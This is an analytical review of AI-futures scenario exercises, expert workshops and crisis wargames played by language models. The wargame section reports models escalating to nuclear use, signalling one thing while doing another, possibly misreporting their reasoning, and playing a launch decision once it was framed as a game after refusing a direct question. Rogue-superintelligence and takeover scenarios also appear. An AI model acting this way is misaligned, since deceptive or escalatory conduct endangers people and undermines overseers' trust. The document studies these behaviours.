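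The story's assumptions do a lot to help the plan succeed. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to both scenarios, admits in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", although its rivals have to behave believably. Later in the story, trustworthy AI advisers help voters and politicians choose good policies, which removes another obstacle. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post noticed that the story doesn't consider that, if the public fears AI and distrusts the companies building it, an American government might take those companies over.

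A plan's success on paper shows only that the authors found assumptions under which it works. A failure is better evidence, because the authors were trying to avoid it. Lifland told AXRP that the *AI 2027* team spent a while trying to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in a two- or three-month slowdown. He said they couldn't make one seem realistic, because the world would need much more time than geopolitics would allow.

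A year later, much the same team wrote a good ending with a ten-year delay, from 2030 to 2040. In it, America shows better judgement and makes a deal with China before the race gets out of hand. The earlier failure therefore showed only that a long slowdown was hard to reach from the situation in *AI 2027*, not that it was impossible. A scenario tests a policy from a particular starting point, so when one fails, a critic should ask which of the two caused the failure.

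Scrutinising a scenario may be most valuable for identifying the assumptions a plan depends on. Plan A requires inspectors to find nearly all the world's AI chips. Alexander reports the project's estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5 per cent. These figures, which a general appeal to cooperate with China would lack, let an engineer who thinks smugglers could hide 10 per cent work out how much sooner the deal would become dangerous.

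The project has responded to the charge of tailoring by calling for more competing scenarios. In *Plan A*, a post on further research, Larsen (2026) calls for a large set of them and observes that nobody has publicly worked through a competing plan in nearly as much depth. *AI 2040* includes shorter scenarios for four alternatives, Plans B, C, D and S, but a co-author said in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch that these got less detail and that some endings were left ambiguous on purpose. Comparisons with Plan A are therefore uneven, since a year of work on Plan S might have solved some of its problems or exposed worse ones.

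Supporters of each plan could write the full version themselves. In a tougher test, a facilitator from outside the project would run Plan A as a game in which a team wins by cheating on the deal without getting caught. This would bring back the independent opponent that Schelling valued in crisis games.

The project also concedes that the test works best for grand plans, because a modest law can be worthwhile without changing the scenario's outcome. Liability, for example, might prevent a dozen smaller accidents and still do nothing about a race between superpowers. The project warns that a detailed scenario can make the people who write it too confident in it, which is one reason the project wants several scenarios.

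### Revised timelines and work in 2026

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median had been close to the story's date when the team began writing, but had become later by publication. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team made few changes. This is a drawback of forecasting with stories, which take longer to revise than numerical estimates.

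Kokotajlo's estimates later moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward his median for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, shortened the estimates slightly again and put AI progress at about 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*.

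The August update relies most on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. This method, which does not draw on the tabletop exercises, assumes in its simplest version that the excess of uplift over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, an excess of 1, and estimated that the excess doubled every five months. Kokotajlo guessed that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, an excess of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the automated coder in spring 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the date would be late 2027.

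The project now forecasts when AI will reach each milestone if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer but leaves out the government decisions that the exercises explore, so a treaty that delayed AI by five years would not make the forecasts wrong.

The AI Futures Project also turned towards policy in 2026. According to its blog, it followed *AI 2040* with proposals for American regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Earlier in the year, the project had graded its predictions for 2025 and published a forecast of Chinese chipmaking technology.

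When the team graded *AI 2027* in August, it found the early 2026 section on coding automation "very on-point". The mid-2026 section, in which China's government consolidates the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring chips, was "more of a miss". The tabletop exercise begins in April 2027 of the story. If the earlier games began at a similar point, they had little to do with either section, so these grades are not evidence for or against the games. The first real test of the games will come when a company builds something like the superhuman programmer that the exercise starts with and governments have to respond.

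## Expert workshops that write scenarios and strategy papers

Experts can also explore AI futures without playing against one another. An organiser might have them discuss several scenarios in a day, comment on drafts over several months, or write papers that contradict each other. These methods suit questions with no obvious opponent, such as what a government should do if AI progress stalls. But nobody has to respond to a rival's move, so any surprises must come from the participants, and the organisers choose both the participants and the questions.

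### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss AI and national security. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

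Participants received a background paper with the scenarios in advance, so they spent the day on the implications. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain that the scenarios combine three uncertainties about AI in 2030:

| Uncertainty | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Progress in capabilities | Stall, plateau, fast, accelerating, exponential |
| Control | Users can reliably control AI, or they cannot |
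| Developers at the frontier | Many, a few close rivals, or one |

Five kinds of progress, two levels of control and three numbers of developers make 30 combinations. The organisers picked five:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but more reliable and widely used | Criminals and terrorists misuse it |
| Precarious Precipice | Close to AGI | People gradually lose their say in decisions |
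| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences that people can control | Their owners go to war |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence that people can control | Its owner becomes a global tyrant |
| Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence) | At least one superintelligence that nobody can control | Humanity dies out |

The organisers preferred extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. They left out AGI as a separate stage, reasoning that a company with AGI could run many fast copies of it and reach superintelligence almost at once. They thought people were very unlikely to be able to control a superintelligence by 2030, but included two scenarios in which people can, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. As a result, three of the five scenarios feature superintelligence by 2030. That proportion reflects what the organisers wanted officials to think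 about and is not an estimate of how likely superintelligence is.

The workshop split the Hyperpower scenario into two versions, one in which China owned the superintelligence and one in which the United States did. Participants could not name any benefits of the Chinese version, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. Several thought an American superintelligence would be less threatening because the United States was Canada's ally. When asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested hoping to stay on good terms with the United States. But even an ally's superintelligence might not make Canada safe. Participants who discussed the American version named nuclear war as the main risk, since a rival might strike before the gap in power grew too wide. They also worried about a military coup inside the United States.

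### What the workshop recommended

Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments must start preparing now for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. They argue that having no plan would be irresponsible even if the chance of that happening were only 5 per cent. They divide policies into "no regrets" actions that would help in most scenarios and "necessary bets" that would mainly help in one. Governments would normally prepare the bets but hold them back until needed. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments may have to go ahead with both kinds, because AI could advance suddenly and the cost of acting is modest compared with the danger.

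Some of the bets work against each other. The list includes antitrust measures to stop one developer from dominating, as in Hyperpower, but the same report names antitrust policy as something that increases the number of leading developers, which would bring the world closer to Hypercompetition. A government needs some idea of which danger is more likely before it places that bet, and the workshop did not estimate this.

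It is also hard to tell how many participants supported each recommendation. The executive summary's list of policies that participants raised includes preventing anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. The priorities from the closing session are milder, and include a government office for AI, international monitoring of AI capabilities, and protection for whistleblowers. The participants who discussed Rogue ASI did want international agreements to prevent it, but a reader of the summary might think that all the participants had asked for a halt.

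Some of the more modest ideas have better support. In discussions of Precarious Precipice, the American version of Hyperpower, and Rogue ASI, participants asked for archives that would preserve knowledge through a disaster. They disagreed about the form, and in the Hyperpower discussion some wanted hidden or non-digital archives so that a superintelligence could not reach them. Archives would also be useful after a war or an ordinary cyberattack, so the case for them does not depend on predicting AI correctly.

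Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary and describe the report as neither authoritative nor comprehensive. They left most of the 30 combinations unexplored, along with variables such as public attitudes and government competence. They also did not consider whether their proposals were politically feasible, arguing that a crisis can quickly change what voters will accept. Participants could comment on a draft, but the final text does not necessarily represent their views.

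In August 2026, a policy forum paper from the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network, cited the exercise without these caveats, as having "concluded governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years". Readers could easily take this to mean that the Canadian government had studied the matter and expected such systems, but the organisers had put superintelligence into three of the scenarios before anyone arrived. Robert Levine's warning about game reports applies to workshop reports too.

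### How the choice of variables decides which futures appear

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a more elaborate method between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff listed 25 factors that could shape AI and cut them to nine that seemed fairly independent of one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, which gave 512 possible sets of answers. The staff discarded sets they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten storylines. Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts.

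The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. In "Plateau", AI hits technical limits. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate. In "Diplomacy", a major AI incident slows development. "Arms Race" follows the rivalry between the United States and China. In "Take-off", AI speeds up its own development until it reaches superintelligence. The paper distinguishes the scenarios mainly by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or several lead it.

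The centre deserves credit for publishing its rules for discarding futures, because readers can check what they removed. One rule excluded any arms race in which AI had not yet sped up AI research. The staff reasoned that governments would not treat AI as such an urgent security matter without rapid gains. The rule fixes two of the nine answers, so it removes 128 of the 512 combinations, or a quarter. But its assumption about how governments behave is debatable. The centre counts it as an arms race if both governments launch projects worth more than $10 billion to outpace each other, and they could easily do that because they wrongly believed a breakthrough was near.

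Another rule seems to have removed a future by accident. The staff assumed that, without an international agreement, the United States could not lead China by less than a year if there was a "clear front-runner", meaning a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. This is correct if the front-runner is American. But if the front-runner were Chinese, the United States would have no lead, which read literally is a lead of less than a year, so the rule excludes that future too.

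RAND's set of eight futures does include a Chinese victory. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, arrange their scenarios by who develops AGI and who gains from it:

| Outcome | Several developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
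| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues drafted scenarios from the existing literature, then interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers, to test and revise them. They acknowledge that most of the interviewees were AI experts, so the scenarios may share their blind spots. The team chose futures for their impact rather than their probability and assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world, so none of its scenarios is equivalent to Plateau or AI Stall. The team also judged each future by what happens to the United States and its rivals, so a future that was terrible for Canada could still count as good.

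Pavel and colleagues say the scenarios demonstrate that centralisation is "a crucial determinant" of the geopolitical outcome. The table cannot demonstrate this, because each of the four outcomes appears in both columns. Centralisation may well matter, for example by making one side's victory more complete. But to show that it affects who wins, the team would need to argue that some outcomes are more likely in one column than in the other.

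The starting point of a discussion can influence it as much as the variables do. In June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute held a workshop in Washington that combined historical examples with backcasting from hopeful outcomes, according to the proceedings (RAND, 2025). RAND's Day After AGI exercises sometimes use backcasting too, but they start from a disaster. Starting from success requires participants to work out what has to go right, including things that emergency planners might not think to list, instead of looking for what to prevent, as they do when they start from a disaster.

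### Commissioned papers and a dispute about speed

Scenario sets tend to merge many people's views into one text. An organiser who wants to preserve disagreement can commission papers from experts who hold different views, then base a discussion on them. In September 2025, Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published a volume of five such papers with RAND. The editors printed them largely as submitted and let each author define AGI. The next month, Perry World House held a two-day conference on AI and international politics for experts and policymakers, which it described in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025).

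In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree most directly about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that a faster race could be safer. She starts from the security dilemma, in which a country that cannot tell whether its rival is preparing to attack or to defend itself assumes the worst and arms, which frightens the rival into doing the same. AI makes the dilemma harder to avoid, because there are no missiles to count and much of the progress is hidden in code and data.

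Kreps therefore thinks the murky period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, and that fast progress that rivals can observe would shorten it. She also thinks AGI could calm crises once it exists. A government considering a blockade could use AGI to forecast how the other side would interpret the move, and rivals whose systems gave similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other.

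Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that racing makes companies and countries cut corners. He points out that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had once held models back for months, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. Better testing procedures might explain some of the change, but Brundage reasons that companies would then have fixed more of the known problems before release. Instead, they kept releasing models with obvious faults, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much.

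Brundage expects the same pressure to make four kinds of crisis more likely. Automated weapons could start a "flash war" before people understood what was happening. A country could attack to stop a rival from getting ahead. Terrorists could use AI to make a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack. People could also lose control of an AI. Brundage's evidence of corner-cutting is good, since anyone can read the companies' policies and compare testing times. His inference from rushed products to wars is more speculative, because armies may be more cautious with weapons than companies are with chatbots.

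The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Kreps defends a fast race in which governments can see roughly how capable each other's systems are, while Brundage argues against a race without common rules. Both would track who is building what through the computing power that AI needs. They also have very different schedules in mind, so a pace Kreps considers fast might seem slow to Brundage. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

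They differ mainly over whether countries in a race would let each other monitor their progress. Kreps concedes that a country that is open while its rival is secretive may put itself at a disadvantage. Faster progress also makes what a country learns about its rival go out of date sooner. Suppose each government gets an accurate estimate of its rival's AI every three months. If capabilities double every year, the rival can improve by about 19 per cent before the next estimate. If they double every month, it can improve eightfold. A faster race might therefore shorten the murky period but make a rival's capabilities harder to judge while it lasts.

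Kreps and Brundage also draw different lessons from the Cold War. Kreps cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba as evidence that uncertainty is dangerous. Brundage replies, in effect, that Washington and Moscow needed many years to develop deterrence and ways of talking to each other, whereas AI could change the balance of power within weeks. These points are compatible, and together they support building channels for information before the race speeds up further.

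Even this volume's summary leaves out some of the disagreement among its contributors. According to the opening pages, they "collectively" consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel", a club of states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. But the cartel is the idea of two contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, and Brundage wants verification modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a traditional arms control institution. Readers can see these differences only because the editors printed the papers in full.

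### Five hard problems and a search for common ground

A framing paper sets out which problems a strategy has to solve, usually without choosing the strategy. In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a widely cited example, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*:

| Problem | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | The first country with AGI gains a sudden, decisive military advantage |
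| Systemic shifts in power | AGI changes what makes countries strong, favouring those that use it best |
| Non-experts with weapons of mass destruction | AGI helps untrained people build, for example, a biological weapon |
| Artificial entities with agency | AI systems act on their own in ways that people cannot control |
| Instability | The pursuit of AGI leads to war, even if nobody achieves it |

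The list of five problems came from a RAND initiative that began in December 2023. According to RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the initiative brought together technologists, strategists, diplomats, economists and philosophers to ask how the American government should respond to AGI. The list is the authors' judgement, supported by arguments rather than a survey or an experiment. RAND's Day After AGI exercises later covered much the same ground, with a rogue AI in Robot Insurgency and an engineered virus in Viral Uplift. The exercises can show what each problem might involve, but they cannot confirm that these are the right five, because RAND already had the list when it ran them.

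An official can use the list to check whether a plan that helps with one problem makes another worse, which someone who considered only one problem at a time would miss. A crash programme to build AGI might protect the United States from another country's wonder weapons, but it could also frighten China into attacking first. Publishing powerful models might spread the economic benefits but also help non-experts build weapons.

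A list can also make officials overlook what it leaves out. The Canadian report includes the danger that one faction, perhaps a company's chief executive or a political leader, uses AI to seize power. None of RAND's five headings covers this danger, although it could arise inside the United States. The omission matters because Mitre presented the five problems to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, and senators may well have used them to decide what to ask about.

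Predd later worked on a paper with a more ambitious aim, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026). According to Fudan University's Chinese summary of the paper (2026), the debate had by 2026 become polarised between people who wanted AI to advance quickly and people who saw it as a threat to humanity's existence. Predd, Baker and colleagues argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI, each of which depends on the other. People must be able to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their own lives, and the world must be stable enough for them to build a society where that is possible.

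Both camps could accept these aims, which helps if each has assumed that the other wants something sinister. But Kreps and Brundage both want stability and still disagree about speed. Someone can favour racing because they think an American lead would keep the peace, or favour a pause because they think nothing else would. A useful next step would be to ask each camp to name a policy it now supports that would fail the shared test, because if neither can, the aims are too vague to guide a government.

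### Keeping dissent visible

Critics can fairly object that a workshop records the consensus of whoever the organisers invited. In this field, many of the invitations go to the same people. The Centre for Future Generations consulted Cass-Beggs and da Mota, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, and Jeff Alstott of RAND. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite both the centre's scenarios and *AI 2027*. If all these projects warn about a race between the United States and China, a minister should not count the warnings as independent.

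Organisers can do a lot about this. The centre's staff first assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. Some experts thought a long, tense standoff was also plausible, so the staff wrote both endings instead of a compromise between them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a forum held in the US Capitol in September 2025. It has separate sections for what the organisers heard and for policy options, and it reprints the papers that participants received beforehand, which helps readers trace where an option came from.

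Organisers can also collect opinions before anyone speaks. In the Delphi method, which the Centre for Future Generations partly followed, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. If half the experts think there is a 5 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2030 and the other half think it is 50 per cent, the average of 27.5 per cent describes nobody's opinion, so the organisers should publish the whole spread. They could also report how many people supported each recommendation, which the Chatham House Rule would allow because a count reveals no names.

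None of these techniques can recover the views of people who did not attend. The simplest remedy is to have someone who disagrees with the organisers choose a second group, which would pick its own variables and write its own scenarios. Any future that appeared in only one group's scenarios would be a good subject for the next workshop.

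## Crisis games played by language models

Most of the methods described so far depend on gathering busy people in a room, so few organisers can repeat an exercise enough times to count how often each outcome occurs. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can read a scenario and write a move within seconds. Researchers have therefore begun to use models to play presidents, cabinets and sometimes the adjudicator.

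Researchers run crisis games with language models for two reasons. Some want a cheap substitute for human players, to learn how a crisis between people might go. Others want to know how the models themselves behave in a crisis, because armed forces are starting to use them. The Pentagon's Thunderforge programme applies agents built on language models to campaign planning, wargaming and resource allocation, with two combatant commands as its first partners, according to *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, 2026).

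A run that is worthless for predicting what people would do can still be valuable for deciding whether to take a model's advice. Suppose a model launches a nuclear weapon where an admiral would have telephoned Moscow. The model has failed as a stand-in for the admiral, but a navy that was planning to ask it for advice has learned that it may escalate when an experienced officer would not.

### Models as substitutes for people

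*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a free program that can run a whole political wargame without people. Each simulated leader gets the story so far and a short description of its character, then writes a plan without seeing the other side's. A moderator, also run by a language model, turns the plans into an account of what happens next. Hogan and Brennen got events that no leader ordered, such as a riot, simply by adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences." The program can finish a tabletop exercise about AI accidents in less than a minute, while a small group of people takes 20 minutes or more.

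Snow Globe randomises its output, so no two runs are the same. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) measures how much models' open-ended answers to a military crisis vary. Because of this variation, a single run is weak evidence, but a few hundred runs show a range of outcomes that would be too expensive to produce with human players.

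The range of outcomes from repeated runs of a crisis game describes the model's behaviour, not that of human decision-makers. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare repeated runs to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. Suppose human cabinets would use force in 10 per cent of crises of a given type, and the model does so in 40 per cent. After 1,000 runs, a researcher would have an estimate of about 40 per cent, give or take 3 points, which is still about 30 points too high for human cabinets. Only a comparison with people could reveal the error.

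Some wargamers doubt that models can replace human players. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call model-only wargaming a "category error", because wargames are a way to study human judgement. Human players bring professional habits and unspoken assumptions, and they can explain themselves in the debrief. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how weird people are.

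League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, would rather widen the definition of a wargame to cover any decision-maker, since people and AI may make future decisions together. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Panda and Reddie accept that researchers can learn about models from model-only games, and League and Dawson agree that such games reveal much more about models than about how people would fight.

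### The first studies

In the best-known early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run eight imaginary countries, choosing from 27 kinds of action, while a separate model described the consequences of each turn. All five models they tested escalated. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that arms races began quickly even when the game opened in a neutral situation and offered peaceful options.

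According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the models' escalation was hard to predict. The model that escalated most was the only one its developers had not trained on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developers adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. This suggests that such training restrains models, but the comparison includes only one model without it, and few governments would use such a model as an adviser. The game has remained in use longer than the models. For example, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts its code to measure legal and moral risks in how models choose targets.

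Games played only by language models could not show whether people would have escalated less. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made that comparison by giving national security experts and models the same two-move crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, players gave orders for a new AI weapon, such as letting it fire automatically or holding fire unless fired upon. They then learned that the president had chosen fully automatic fire and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. In the second move, they recommended a response, with options ranging from preserving the status quo to invasion. The researchers also varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's reaction.

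The game offered 21 yes-or-no choices, and the models' answers overlapped with the experts' on about half of them. This count treats every choice as equally important, so a model that differed from the experts only on whether to invade would score 95 per cent and still be a very poor substitute for them. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the experiment as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models were also poor at reflecting differences in players' backgrounds, so an organiser cannot find out how a particular cabinet would react simply by describing its members to a model.

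### Payne's nuclear tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied the models themselves by having three of them, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns across seven crisis scenarios.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and Payne gave each a score from −95 to 1,000 that he did not show the models. Occasionally the program replaced a model's action with a more escalatory one to represent an accident, and only that model was told.

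Payne reports how often each model crossed four thresholds:

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | Tactical nuclear use (450+) | Strategic nuclear threat (850+) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Panda and Reddie give a higher figure, with tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. This is compatible with the table, whose percentages are per side rather than per game. Each model played 14 sides, including both sides of the game against itself, so the table's percentages together correspond to 32 of 42 sides, or 76 per cent. If each side crossed the threshold independently at that rate, at least one side would do so in about 94 per cent of games (1 − 0.24²).

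"Use" may also be slightly too strong a word. The thresholds are points on one scale, so a side that jumped straight to threatening a strategic strike, at 850, would apparently count as having passed 450 even if it had fired nothing. Finding out how often weapons were used would require a count of the actions that involved firing them.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. The absence of concessions is more surprising than the nuclear use, and it does not depend on where Payne drew the thresholds.

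Deadlines seemed to matter a lot for GPT-5.2. In games without one, it crossed the tactical threshold on 17 per cent of the sides it played and won none of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 per cent. However, Payne points out that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain some of the difference.

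The models also produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but at nuclear levels it usually went further than it had announced. Gemini wrote that "my reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait". In one game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12 and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won.

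In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne wanted to learn why the models acted as they did as well as what they did. The transcripts are suggestive evidence of the models' reasons, but League and Dawson warn that models can misreport their reasoning. Payne also takes the results as support for Schelling's ideas about commitment. That support is weak, because the models have almost certainly trained on Schelling's work or on writers who quote him, and may only be repeating Cold War strategy from their training data.

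### League and Dawson's three cases

League and Dawson expected similar escalation when they had models play two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. In the first case, the two sides demonstrated nuclear weapons but avoided war. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without nuclear demonstrations.

In the first two cases, each side set its own aims. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. They suspect that escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than from anything built into the model.

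This idea is worth pursuing, but it rests on very little data. League and Dawson ran each case only a few times, and they say that these runs cannot settle the question. Their players also described moves in their own words, while Payne's chose from a list, so either difference might explain why the first two cases stayed calm. An explicit goal would probably make human players more aggressive too, since a general ordered to win a border dispute will consider options that one without orders would not.

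### Three explanations for escalation

The first possible cause is the model itself. Payne's three models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules alone cannot explain their behavior. Panda and Reddie blame the training data. Nuclear strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about ending a war or tolerating defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials keep their doubts private, so a model can read only the threats. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both of the 2024 studies, has a similar explanation. "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," she told Politico, as quoted by The Decoder.

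Models may well have a tendency to escalate, but it seems to need a trigger. If the tendency were enough on its own, models should escalate nearly everywhere, but GPT-5.2 seldom did so without a deadline, and League and Dawson's players avoided war twice.

The second possible cause is the prompt and the rules, and the evidence for this is better. Hogan and Brennen ran a crisis between two fictional countries 20 times for each of three combinations of leaders. The doves had instructions to avoid war at all costs, and the hawks to pursue national aims even if that meant starting one:

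| Leaders | Runs with armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| One dove, one hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

Chance could easily explain the difference between one conflict and four, but not between one and 14. The result fits League and Dawson's suspicion about goals. It also helps explain why describing players' backgrounds made so little difference in the earlier experiment, since models may follow a stated aim more readily than they infer one from a biography. But the hawks' instructions explicitly allowed war, so the models were partly just following them.

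Smaller changes to the prompt can matter too. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple interventions to the game Rivera's team had used and substantially reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nuclear game and changed only the language of the prompt. Its full title suggests using Japanese to avoid such a recommendation. Several of the models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch, but all nine played when the researchers presented the question as a move in an academic game. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) states its main finding in its title. A launch in a game is therefore poor evidence that the same model would recommend one to an official who asked for advice.

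The adjudicator is the third possible cause, and researchers have studied it least. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated its chosen action. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once. The last column of Payne's table therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order if it is read as a measure of their choices.

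When the adjudicator is also a language model, its influence is harder to see. In Hogan and Brennen's game, two leaders told to avoid war at all costs still ended up in an armed conflict once. One of the leaders may have blundered, or the moderator may have introduced the fighting as an unexpected consequence. Developers who use one model to grade another have similar problems with biased judges, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes improving this grading with the practices of traditional wargame adjudicators.

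### An experiment that would separate them

League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one scenario and one fixed model version. They would vary whether players choose from a menu and whether the game sets their goals. This is the right place to start, but it could not show how much the results depend on the model or the adjudicator, because neither would change.

A larger version would test every combination of the four factors. Three models, two kinds of goal, two move formats and two adjudicators make 24 combinations, and 30 runs of each would take 720 games. To measure the effect of goals, researchers would compare the 360 games in which Red had orders to win with the 360 in which it set its own aims. A difference of more than about 7 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance. The same games would show whether the factors interact, for example if one model escalated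 only when it was given both a goal and a menu that included nuclear weapons.

The adjudicator also needs testing, because its rulings affect what the players respond to next. Researchers could give the same pair of moves, such as a blockade and a naval patrol, to a fixed set of rules, a language model and a human expert, so that any difference in outcome would come from the adjudicator. They could then give each outcome to the same players and see whether their next moves diverged. They should also record each model's choice separately from the outcome, which would have prevented the confusion over GPT-5.2.

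*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) shows that this approach can work on a small scale. It tested seven models in a three-player game under five versions of the rule that decided who suffered the consequences, with everything else unchanged. It concludes that safety depends on such rules as well as on the choice of model. The players cannot communicate or form alliances, so the result may not carry over to a diplomatic crisis.

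Anyone who wants to replace human players with models also needs to run human groups in at least some of the 24 combinations, to check that people respond to a goal or a menu as the models do. Assessing a model as a military adviser requires testing the exact model, instructions and software that the military plans to use. Some of those tests should look like ordinary staff work, because the model may behave differently when the prompt describes a game.

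New benchmarks could help with the second aim. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. In December, Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) described the benchmark as a way to see how models answer nuclear-policy questions before anyone uses those models in real decisions. It also stated that AI should not make nuclear decisions. If a model gave restrained answers to such questions but launched weapons in a game, researchers would have reason to suspect the game's rules.

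### Should such games inform policy?

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, a paper with Mark Riedl, argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Outsiders must be able to check each step. The argument follows a 2025 review of 100 studies of AI in wargames, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues' *Shall We Play a Game?*

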